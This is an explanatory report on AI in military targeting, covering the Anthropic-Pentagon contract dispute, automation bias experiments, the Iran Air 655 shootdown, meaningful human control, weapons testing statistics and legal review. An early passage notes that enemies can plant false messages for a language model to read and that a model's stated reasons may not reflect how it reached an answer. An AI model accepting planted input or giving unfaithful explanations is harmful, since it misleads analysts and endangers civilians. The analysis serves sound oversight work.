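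A model can also count the same evidence several times. Suppose three agencies each report that a house is a command post, but all three rely on one intercepted call. If the odds before the call were 1 to 49 and the call multiplies them by 10, the probability that the house is a command post rises from 2% to 17%. A model that treats the three reports as independent multiplies the odds by 10 three times and puts the probability at 95%. Human analysts make this mistake too, but they may know that two of the agencies share a source, and a model can account for that only if someone has put it in the data.

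The wording of a question can also affect a language model's answer. An officer who asks "Which of these buildings is the headquarters?" assumes that one of them is, and the model may accept that assumption instead of answering that none of them fits. Enemies can exploit the same tendency to accept input by planting false messages where they expect the software to read them.

Asking the model for its reasons helps only partly, because its explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. A better safeguard is to attach a source and date to every claim and show the analyst the evidence both for and against a target. Analysts under time pressure may not use such a display, however.

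### Google's withdrawal and return

The first public dispute over a supplier's limits also concerned Maven. Google provided technology for the project in its early days but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir took over shortly afterwards, and the programme continued. In June 2018, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

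Google dropped both commitments in February 2025. In an accompanying blog post, two Google executives argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. According to CSIS, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed by 2026 to supply their models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### Anthropic's two limits

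In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and in July 2025 the Pentagon expanded the work with its own contract. The terms allowed Claude to help with intelligence and targeting but prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both phrases from the later court opinion.

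In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that its use in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets* reported that Claude was still being used in the war on Iran.

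In a statement on the day of Anthropic's refusal, Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but said that today's leading AI models were not reliable enough to run them and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. The errors described above partly support this. A supplier also knows things about its model's failures that a customer may not. However, the military can run its own tests, and knows more about the mission and the consequences of not having such a weapon.

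The limit also depends on the distinction between proposing a target and deciding to attack it, which Lavender shows can be slight in practice. Under Anthropic's terms, Claude could propose a target as long as a person made the decision. A person who spent 20 seconds on that decision would satisfy the contract but let through almost as many of the model's errors as an autonomous weapon would.

The government argues that elected officials, Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that a company selling them software should have no say. It also argues that the law already forbids unlawful attacks, and that a company's limits could cause problems during an operation, for instance if officers had to work out whether a use was "autonomous" under the contract. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) describes the central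 issue as the Pentagon's freedom not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions might interfere with essential operations.

How much a supplier concedes by accepting "any lawful use" therefore depends on what the law forbids. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, and the main American restriction on them is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. In practice, the supplier is accepting whatever policy the department later adopts within the law of war.

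### Two designations, two courts

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. A federal court in California sided with Anthropic over one designation, which it regarded as retaliation for the company's speech. The other was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in Claude's continued use. One of the department's concerns was that Anthropic could influence how its models behave.

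That concern applies well beyond Anthropic, because any company can change how its model behaves by updating it. Besides ending a contract, the designation required the Pentagon's other suppliers to remove Claude from the products they use in their work for the department, a much heavier penalty than losing one customer.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the one in California. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s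 Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A win for Anthropic would limit how the government may punish a supplier that refuses its terms. The Pentagon would still be free to reject Anthropic's terms, and it already has agreements with three of the company's competitors.

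## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's errors

Anthropic's insistence that a person make the final decision reflects a common assumption that a military AI system is safe if someone approves each attack or can veto it. The assumption holds only if that person notices when the software is wrong.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. An operator may act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). **Algorithm aversion** is the opposite tendency, rejecting a system's output in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the system is more reliable. In targeting, automation bias leads operators to miss mistaken attacks they should stop, while algorithm aversion leads them to discard correct identifications, including warnings that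 an aircraft is friendly.

### How many errors a review has to catch

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 30% of the errors, they stop 30 wrong attacks and approve 70. Even if they approve all 900 correct proposals, 7.2% of the approved attacks are wrong. To meet the 95% bar from the rocket-launcher example, reviewers would have to catch at least 53 of the 100 errors.

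A high rejection rate is not evidence of a good review. If 100 of 1,000 proposals were wrong, someone who rejected 30% at random would catch about 30 errors but also throw out about 270 correct proposals, and about 10% of the approved attacks would still be wrong.

One officer who reviews 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour shift has 29 seconds for each, while ten officers sharing the work have nearly five minutes per proposal. The extra time helps only if they have something to check the proposal against, such as the original reports or a different sensor.

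Supervisors with a veto have a different problem, because attacks go ahead whether or not anyone is watching. Suppose attacks begin at random, $\lambda$ per minute on average, and each takes $s$ minutes from start to finish. A supervisor who watches one attack at a time will be busy when a new one begins in this share of cases:

$$\frac{\lambda s}{1+\lambda s}$$

If each attack is a 20-second dive and one begins every five minutes, about 6% go unwatched. At two a minute, 40% do.

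More accurate software can also make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade cuts the wrong proposals from 100 to 20, and reviewers who now rarely see an error catch 5% of them instead of 30%. Wrong attacks fall from 70 to 19, but the reviewers stop one wrong attack instead of 30.

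### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to look and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

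Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. About half of the advice was right, so the share of changes that were improvements is a better sign of good judgement than how often people changed their answers. Among participants who had done badly during practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% for AI advice as their knowledge and experience of AI increased.

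People also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. In those rounds they apparently had less time to look and the aircraft was more hidden, so the increase could be due to time pressure, the poorer view or both.

A weakness of the experiment is that most participants could hardly tell the aircraft apart, so they had little basis for rejecting bad advice. During practice, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than tossing a coin.

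Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets' practice score was 77%, against 52% for the civilians. In the easier rounds, when the AI gave wrong advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

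The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, and relying more on well-tested systems would be sensible in service. But in the experiment the "well tested" advice was wrong as often as any other, so the result also shows that a reassuring description can sway trained people.

The paper's figure for algorithm aversion is less convincing. It reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Because the paper counts advice as followed only if the cadet changed an answer to match it, a cadet who was right from the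 start may have been counted as rejecting correct advice. The 45% is therefore probably a poor measure of distrust.

Other research also suggests that expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that suited their expertise, whereas many of the other nine used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome.

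There are still reasons to expect worse results in war than at West Point. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, while an officer reviewing a target list sees the software's answer first. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, such as failing to notice a target's ambulance markings because no alert appeared.

### When a person and software do better together

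A person can improve on software that is more accurate than they are. Suppose the software picks wrongly between friend and enemy in 10% of cases and the person in 20%, and their errors are independent. They agree in 74% of cases, and when they agree they are wrong only 2.7% of the time:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 2.7\%$$

Holding fire whenever the person and the software disagree leads to far fewer errors per decision than either would make alone, but leaves about a quarter of cases undecided. If the person just copies the software, the benefit disappears and the error rate is 10%. If the person always overrides the software when they disagree, the error rate is 20%, which is worse than having no reviewer.

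Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024, mostly on civilian tasks, and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to gain when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to lose when the AI alone was more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs get users to check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

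### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used data tapes from the ship's advanced Aegis air-defence system to compare what the computers recorded with what the crew believed.

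The Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats when the Airbus took off for Dubai at 9:47 a.m., 27 minutes late. The plane had left from Bandar Abbas, a civilian and military airport where Iran had recently moved some F-14 fighters. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account from the US Navy's history office, adds that the cruiser had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders.

Aegis tracked the airliner climbing steadily along its assigned airway and received only a transponder code of the kind airliners use. But an operator who queried the transponder separately also got a reply in a mode that Iranian F-14s used. That reply probably came from a military plane on the ground, because the area his equipment queried did not move with the aircraft and he had left it on the airport for almost 90 seconds. He announced an F-14, and another operator put that label on the ship's large display.

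A sailor checked the airline schedule but overlooked the flight's listing, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, William Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the aircraft was still labelled an F-14. The crew broadcast repeated warnings on distress frequencies and got no answer. They did not try the frequencies used by the air traffic controllers, who were in contact with the pilot for much of the flight.

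When the Airbus was about 15 miles away, an operator began reporting that it was descending, although Aegis showed it above 11,000 feet and still climbing. The large displays in front of Rogers could not show live altitude, so he relied on his air-defence adviser, who had the correct figure on his own console but did not check it. "I had no reason to doubt them", the adviser said of his colleagues. Rogers fired when the airliner was ten miles away. He had known of it for less than four minutes and had spent much of that time dealing with the speedboats.

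The investigation suggested that stress had led the operator to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected, which its medical advisers called "scenario fulfillment". Cox gives a more mechanical explanation. The airliner's track number had changed, and the computer had reassigned the old number to an American jet descending towards its carrier. Rogers asked about the old number and was told that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet, not the airliner. The investigation's timeline gives this some support, as it shows an operator briefly calling up the old number when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Both explanations could be partly right.

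The investigators concluded that if Rogers had relied on the ship's system alone, he "might not have engaged". The case is therefore evidence against simply trusting human judgement, but it does not show that Aegis would have done better by itself. Kahn and colleagues overstate what the system did when they write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the Department of Defense investigation that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis had the right altitude and transponder code, but people had to interpret them.

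Senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have determined the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. General George Crist of Central Command thought the false report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe recommended putting vital data on the large displays and looking into a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

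The captain of a less advanced ship nearby, the frigate USS Sides, saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily and had no fighter radar, and he correctly judged it to be an airliner. His judgment might have been the most useful human check that morning, but he kept it to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture from its Aegis system.

### What control has to include

These cases lacked what campaigners and scholars call **meaningful human control**. The term used in the Geneva talks is "human judgement and control". Kozlovski explains that writers added the word "meaningful" because people are expected to supervise systems that work far faster and on a far larger scale than humans can, though the word's legal meaning remains vague.

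*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that a person in the loop has meaningful control only if they also have adequate information and options, the psychological capacity to respond in the circumstances, and a realistic idea of what the system can do. Someone supervising attacks therefore needs understanding, time, the authority to refuse and a working way to intervene. Rogers had the authority and the firing key, but he had little time and a false picture of the aircraft.

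Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for control:

- **Tracking** requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If children were near the target, the system would register them and the attack would change accordingly. If they were not, it would not report them. One correct result is not enough, since it could be luck.
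- **Tracing** requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person in the system's design or use who understood what it could do and their own responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink beforehand.

These conditions do not require a person to approve every attack. The reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or lawmakers rather than those of its operator. Other scholars, including Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro, insist that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda holds that careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures can be enough.

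### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

Requiring approval satisfies the tracking condition only if the reviewer would notice the facts that make an attack wrong. Officers described a 20-second check of Lavender's targets that covered only the target's sex, which would not meet this condition. Israel disputes their account. The tracing condition is easier to satisfy in this case because the people who set the procedure reportedly knew that the list contained errors.

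Lavender arguably did track its commanders' reasons, since they had accepted those errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals, and that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant. Their theory can therefore show that a reviewer has no real influence, but deciding whether the commanders' reasons were good enough takes a separate moral or legal argument.

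A supervisor with a veto can stop an attack in response to a new fact only if the fact appears while there is still time to abort, the communications link still works and the supervisor is watching. If the supervisor was busy with another attack, responsibility may lie with whoever gave one person too many weapons to watch, provided they understood the consequences.

Limits set in advance let a commander respond to reasons before launch. After that, only the weapon's software can respond to new facts. Such limits may be enough for a weapon that hunts military submarines in a closed stretch of sea, but not for one in a town, where a target's status can change without the recogniser detecting it. Tracing also requires the commander to know how the recogniser performs where the weapon will be used.

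Limits can also make approval more useful. If tighter restrictions on area and target type cut the 1,000 proposals to 200, an officer on an eight-hour shift has 144 seconds for each instead of 29. That is still too little time to read many intelligence reports, but it may be enough to compare the proposal with a second sensor and call the unit nearest the target.

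## Testing, legal review and approval before use

A commander who confines a weapon to one valley needs to know how often it will pick the wrong target there. Armies try to find out by testing weapons before they enter service. Such testing is routine for shells and ordinary missiles, but it relies on several assumptions that do not hold for trained software.

### Why trained software is harder to test

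Engineers test a fuze by firing samples from a production batch in heat, cold and damp. A fuze that works at minus 30 degrees and at plus 40 will very probably work at 10, because its materials change gradually in between. Recognisers are less predictable. In Shaya's radar experiments, changing the viewing angle by 15 degrees made accuracy fall sharply.

There are also far too many situations to test. Ten vehicle types, ten kinds of terrain, four seasons, five kinds of weather, 24 viewing directions, five distances and four kinds of camouflage make 960,000 combinations. Three thousand trials, each of a different combination, would cover 0.3% of them. The list also leaves out smoke, battle damage and anything the enemy might invent.

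Failures can also affect many weapons at once. A faulty fuze usually spoils one shell, but if a recogniser misidentifies snow-covered buses as troop carriers, every drone with a copy of it can make the same mistake on the same day.

Each retraining also makes a new system. When Liezenga and colleagues trained a detector further on drone footage, it got better on views from the air but worse on views from the ground, so the earlier ground tests would have overstated the new version's performance.

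### How many trials are enough

Suppose an army wants to show that a weapon wrongly attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the harmless vehicles it encounters. Let $p$ be the true rate. If the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a wrong engagement is $(1-p)^n$. The army wants a weapon with a rate of one in 1,000 to have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, so it needs

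$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon's error rate is below $p$, testers need about $3/p$ trials without a mistake, because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3,000 trials. If the weapon makes one mistake during the test, the army needs about 4,740 trials to support the same claim, and with two mistakes it needs about 6,300.

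To pass reliably, a weapon has to err much less often than the limit allows. One that errs once in 2,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. At one error in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but real ones often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 encounters come from 30 flights with 100 encounters each. Vehicles on the same flight share the same light, weather and terrain, so the results tend to be alike. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of encounters per flight and $\rho$ runs from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical results). With $\rho = 0.1$, the 3,000 encounters count as about 275 independent ones. Even with no failures, they would show only that the error rate is below about one in 90.

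Trials also have to reflect the real conditions of use. If a tenth of the vehicles in the war appear in snow, and the weapon wrongly attacks 5% of those, its overall error rate is at least one in 200. Desert trials would not reveal this, even if the weapon made no errors in them. In the summer of 2026, states in Geneva discussed a draft with testing requirements that include evaluation in "realistic and variable operational environments". The ICRC calls these requirements essential.

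Rare objects need trials of their own. If 1% of the vehicles are ambulances, 3,000 trials will include about 30. A system could get all 30 right and still attack more than 9% of ambulances, even with an overall rate of mistaken attacks below one in 1,000. Testers can include 3,000 ambulances instead, but then they need to know how common ambulances are in the field to work out the overall rate.

These calculations don't account for an opponent who searches for the weapon's mistakes. The program that beat KataGo, a Go-playing system, found a weakness that millions of ordinary games had not exposed, so armies also need testers who try to make the weapon fail.

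### What simulation can add

At 20 live encounters a day, 3,000 trials take 150 days, and they would have to be repeated after the next retraining. A simulator can run 3,000 trials overnight. It can also stage scenes that nobody would stage with live weapons, such as a child running out during the final dive.

However, simulated trials are evidence about the real weapon only as far as the simulator matches reality. Engineers can check this by recreating live trials in the simulator and comparing the outcomes. Let $d$ be how often the two disagree. Then

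$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + d$$

If 300 matched trials show no disagreement, then by the $3/p$ rule the disagreement rate $d$ is below about 1%. Even a million flawless simulated encounters would then show only that the real error rate is below about 1%. To show an error rate below one in 1,000 this way, the army needs about 3,000 matched live trials, as many as without the simulator.

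If the simulator reproduces sensors and terrain faithfully, the army can use it to test each retrained version without repeating all the live trials. This is risky for target recognisers, because a new version may rely on details, such as the texture of grass, that the old one did not use and the simulator renders badly. Each version therefore still needs some live trials. Testers also need a different simulator from the one used in training, since the software may have learned to exploit that one's quirks.

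Simulation is also a good way to find failures. Engineers can search millions of simulated scenes for the few that cause mistakes, then recreate those with real vehicles. In December 2025 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, made 13 recommendations to modernise Pentagon testing. It urged more iterative testing and the use of digital twins, simulations that engineers keep updating with data from the real system.

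### An assurance case for a gun and for a drone

Test results need an argument to connect them to a decision. An **assurance case** sets out a claim about a system, the argument for it, the evidence for each step, and the conditions under which the claim no longer holds. Britain's defence ministry has long used one type, the safety case, which its standard describes as a structured argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

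One example is a gun that shoots down mortar bombs aimed at a desert base. The claim is that it will fire at fewer than one in 10,000 of the harmless objects its radar tracks.

1. The gun fires only at objects that fall towards the base within a certain range of speeds. Engineers have read this rule in the software and checked it against recorded tracks of mortar bombs.
2. Almost nothing harmless flies like that here. The airspace is closed, and in three months the radar recorded 40,000 tracks of birds, drones and aircraft, none of which met the rule. If the tracks are independent, this puts the rate below one in 13,000.
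3. Shells that miss burst in the air, and the fragments fall on fenced ground. Firing trials and a survey of the area support this.
4. An operator can stop the gun. Drills support this only weakly, because a mortar bomb may be in the air for just 20 seconds, so the case should not depend on it.

The claim lapses if the software or radar changes, the airspace reopens, people move onto the fenced ground, the base starts using a drone that dives steeply, or someone widens the firing rule to catch a new enemy weapon. A case like this for the Patriot batteries in 2003 would have failed at the second step, because their criteria were so broad that they matched a British jet descending towards its base.

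The case for the gun doesn't carry over to a drone that searches a town for rocket launchers. The first step is weaker because nobody can read the recogniser's rule, so the army has to rely on tests. The second step fails because the town is full of vans, buses and fuel tankers. The army can't clear them out, and it can't record a representative sample in advance because traffic on the day of an attack will include people fleeing. To support this step, the army would need thousands of trials in that town under those conditions. A high score elsewhere isn't a substitute, even if the recogniser is in fact very good. The town also has no fenced ground for the third step.

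The army could instead limit its claim to, for example, a drone that attacks only tanks, for ten minutes, along a stretch of front that civilians have left. A monitor like those that keep fighter jets above a minimum altitude could enforce the boundary.

### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls for much of the same evidence. It requires realistic testing of the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it covers, to give "sufficient confidence" that they work against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get input from an operator. The directive calls on the services to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but sets no maximum error rate. It makes a senior official responsible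 for overseeing the minimum thresholds.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They check the test results, the legal review, the training and the controls, and whether the design accounts for risks to non-targets.

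The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

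Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense for the gun at the desert base, but Patriot in its automatic mode would apparently qualify too, and it killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Many anti-drone weapons probably also qualify. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued guidance in November 2026 meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding such weapons.

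The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". As worded, the waiver covers the review but not the directive's separate section on testing. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes a legislative provision that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and how long it is expected to last.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

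Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government called the word "a flexible term" because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations.

The flexibility makes sense because nobody could approve each shot against a volley of mortar bombs, but a commander can judge beforehand whether to switch the gun on. But the same phrase could also permit a drone to search a town, if senior officials considered the commander's judgement at launch to be enough. How strict the rule is therefore depends on the reviewers and the evidence they demand.

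The phrase may also end up in law. A draft bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require the secretary to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgement and "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI. According to LawAI, versions of the 2027 defence bill also contain provisions on autonomous weapons. A law would be harder to change than a directive, but it would still leave "appropriate" undefined.

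### Whether the directive has changed

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the secretary of war to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year after that. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, and the 2023 text is the latest public version.

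The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. It ordered standard test methods within 120 days and a plan that includes an AI test range.

A week after the memorandum, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. If the victims were citizens of an allied country, that country might withdraw permission for American forces to use its bases. Average error rates would not capture this risk, because the enemy would choose the situation.

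### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The services run most of their own tests and have reasons to want their weapons to pass. Congress therefore created a separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, this office also judges whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the testing standards.

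On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's weapons testing office. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and later recovered to 45. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also gives the figures of 30 and 45, but its unit-by-unit list of posts for May 2025 adds up to only 89. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the loss at nearly 100 posts, which fits the higher starting figure. On either count, the cuts removed at least half of the office's civilian posts.

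The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. The cuts explain only part of this fall, because some programmes had finished testing or merged, and the Pentagon had cancelled others. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 projects in a fast-track process for new weapons. The office's staff told GAO that the services might use that process to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

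Staff said they had to assess weapons outside their expertise, and Defense News mentions gaps in electronic warfare. These gaps matter a great deal for drones that must work under jamming. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that had handled emerging technologies.

Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025 he defended his wider changes to how the Pentagon buys weapons by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers can die because a useful weapon arrives late, but a flaw that testers miss in a recogniser becomes an operational risk as soon as the army uses it, and may affect every copy. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would arrive with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of this happening.

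### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's closest equivalent to Directive 3000.09 is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, whereas the American directive covers only weapon systems. A program that ranks people as possible targets would therefore fall under JSP 936 even though a person decides on each attack. The British rules also require defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and set the level of scrutiny according to the risk.

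The American directive is more specific about who must approve an autonomous weapon and which weapons are exempt. British policy rules out weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one. Neither country's rules set a public error rate of the kind needed for the calculation of 3,000 trials.

China and Russia have published much less. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five traits of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it develops by itself in ways people do not expect. A weapon that people can switch off would apparently not count as unacceptable. The paper concerns what states should ban and gives no standard for testing the weapons that would still be allowed. The concept that Russia's defence ministry adopted in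 2022 for weapons with AI sets out general principles, such as human responsibility.

Either country may have strict internal tests that it keeps secret. But if Ukrainian officials are right about the drones found near Zaporizhzhia, Russia is trying out target-selection software on inhabited towns.

### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty starts when the state studies or develops the weapon, and also covers weapons bought from abroad. Britain, China and Russia are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews.

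Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the results. In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre conduct the reviews. In the United States, lawyers from the military services do so, and the Pentagon's general counsel coordinates the reviews of autonomous weapons that need senior approval. States usually keep their findings secret. The December 2025 draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems only encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

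When lawyers review a rifle bullet, they mainly ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether a soldier can aim it. They can leave it to the soldier to distinguish lawful targets from civilians in a particular battle. In an autonomous weapon, software does part of the distinguishing, so lawyers have to ask how well it performs and in which environments. Legal training does not help them answer this, so they need test results and engineers who can explain them. If their review rests on 3,000 desert trials, they can reasonably approve the weapon only for deserts.

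Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but an army may treat decision-support software, such as a program that ranks targets, as office software and never send it to the lawyers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Lawyers would then have a clear reason to examine a system like Lavender before anyone relied on its list of targets.

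### When the weapon changes after approval

A legal review applies to the version the lawyers examined. The GGE on LAWS draft calls for a new review when a modification has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Neither text defines how large a change must be to require a new review. An engineer may add 500 pictures of snow-covered tanks and see a small improvement, even though the recogniser has become worse at telling tractors from tanks.

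A full review of every update would be too slow in a war where the enemy changes its jamming or camouflage every few weeks. One practical answer is for lawyers to approve a range of changes in advance. They would agree on the permitted target types, areas and error rates, and on the tests that every update must pass. An update within the range could enter service once it passed those tests, and any other update would go back to the lawyers. American regulators already allow something similar for medical software that uses AI.

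This arrangement has a statistical trap. At 95% confidence, a version that is just bad enough to deserve failure still has a 5% chance of passing. If engineers produce 20 such versions and give each a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The army has to record failed tests and demand stronger evidence as the failures accumulate. Reusing the same test images makes a pass less convincing, because engineers gradually fit the software to those images.

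Software from outside suppliers needs the same control. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents unannounced updates, but the government still has to test the ones it approves. Review before use doesn't work for a weapon that keeps learning during a mission, because nobody has reviewed the version that makes the next attack.

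Distribution shift can also make an approval outdated even if the software hasn't changed, for instance when a militia starts to use the same pickups as local farmers. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and the way the weapon is used. Suppose testing put the rate of wrong engagements at one in 1,000, and investigators find three in the first 500 engagements. If the test rate still held, the chance of three or more would be only 1.4%, which is a strong reason to suspend the weapon.

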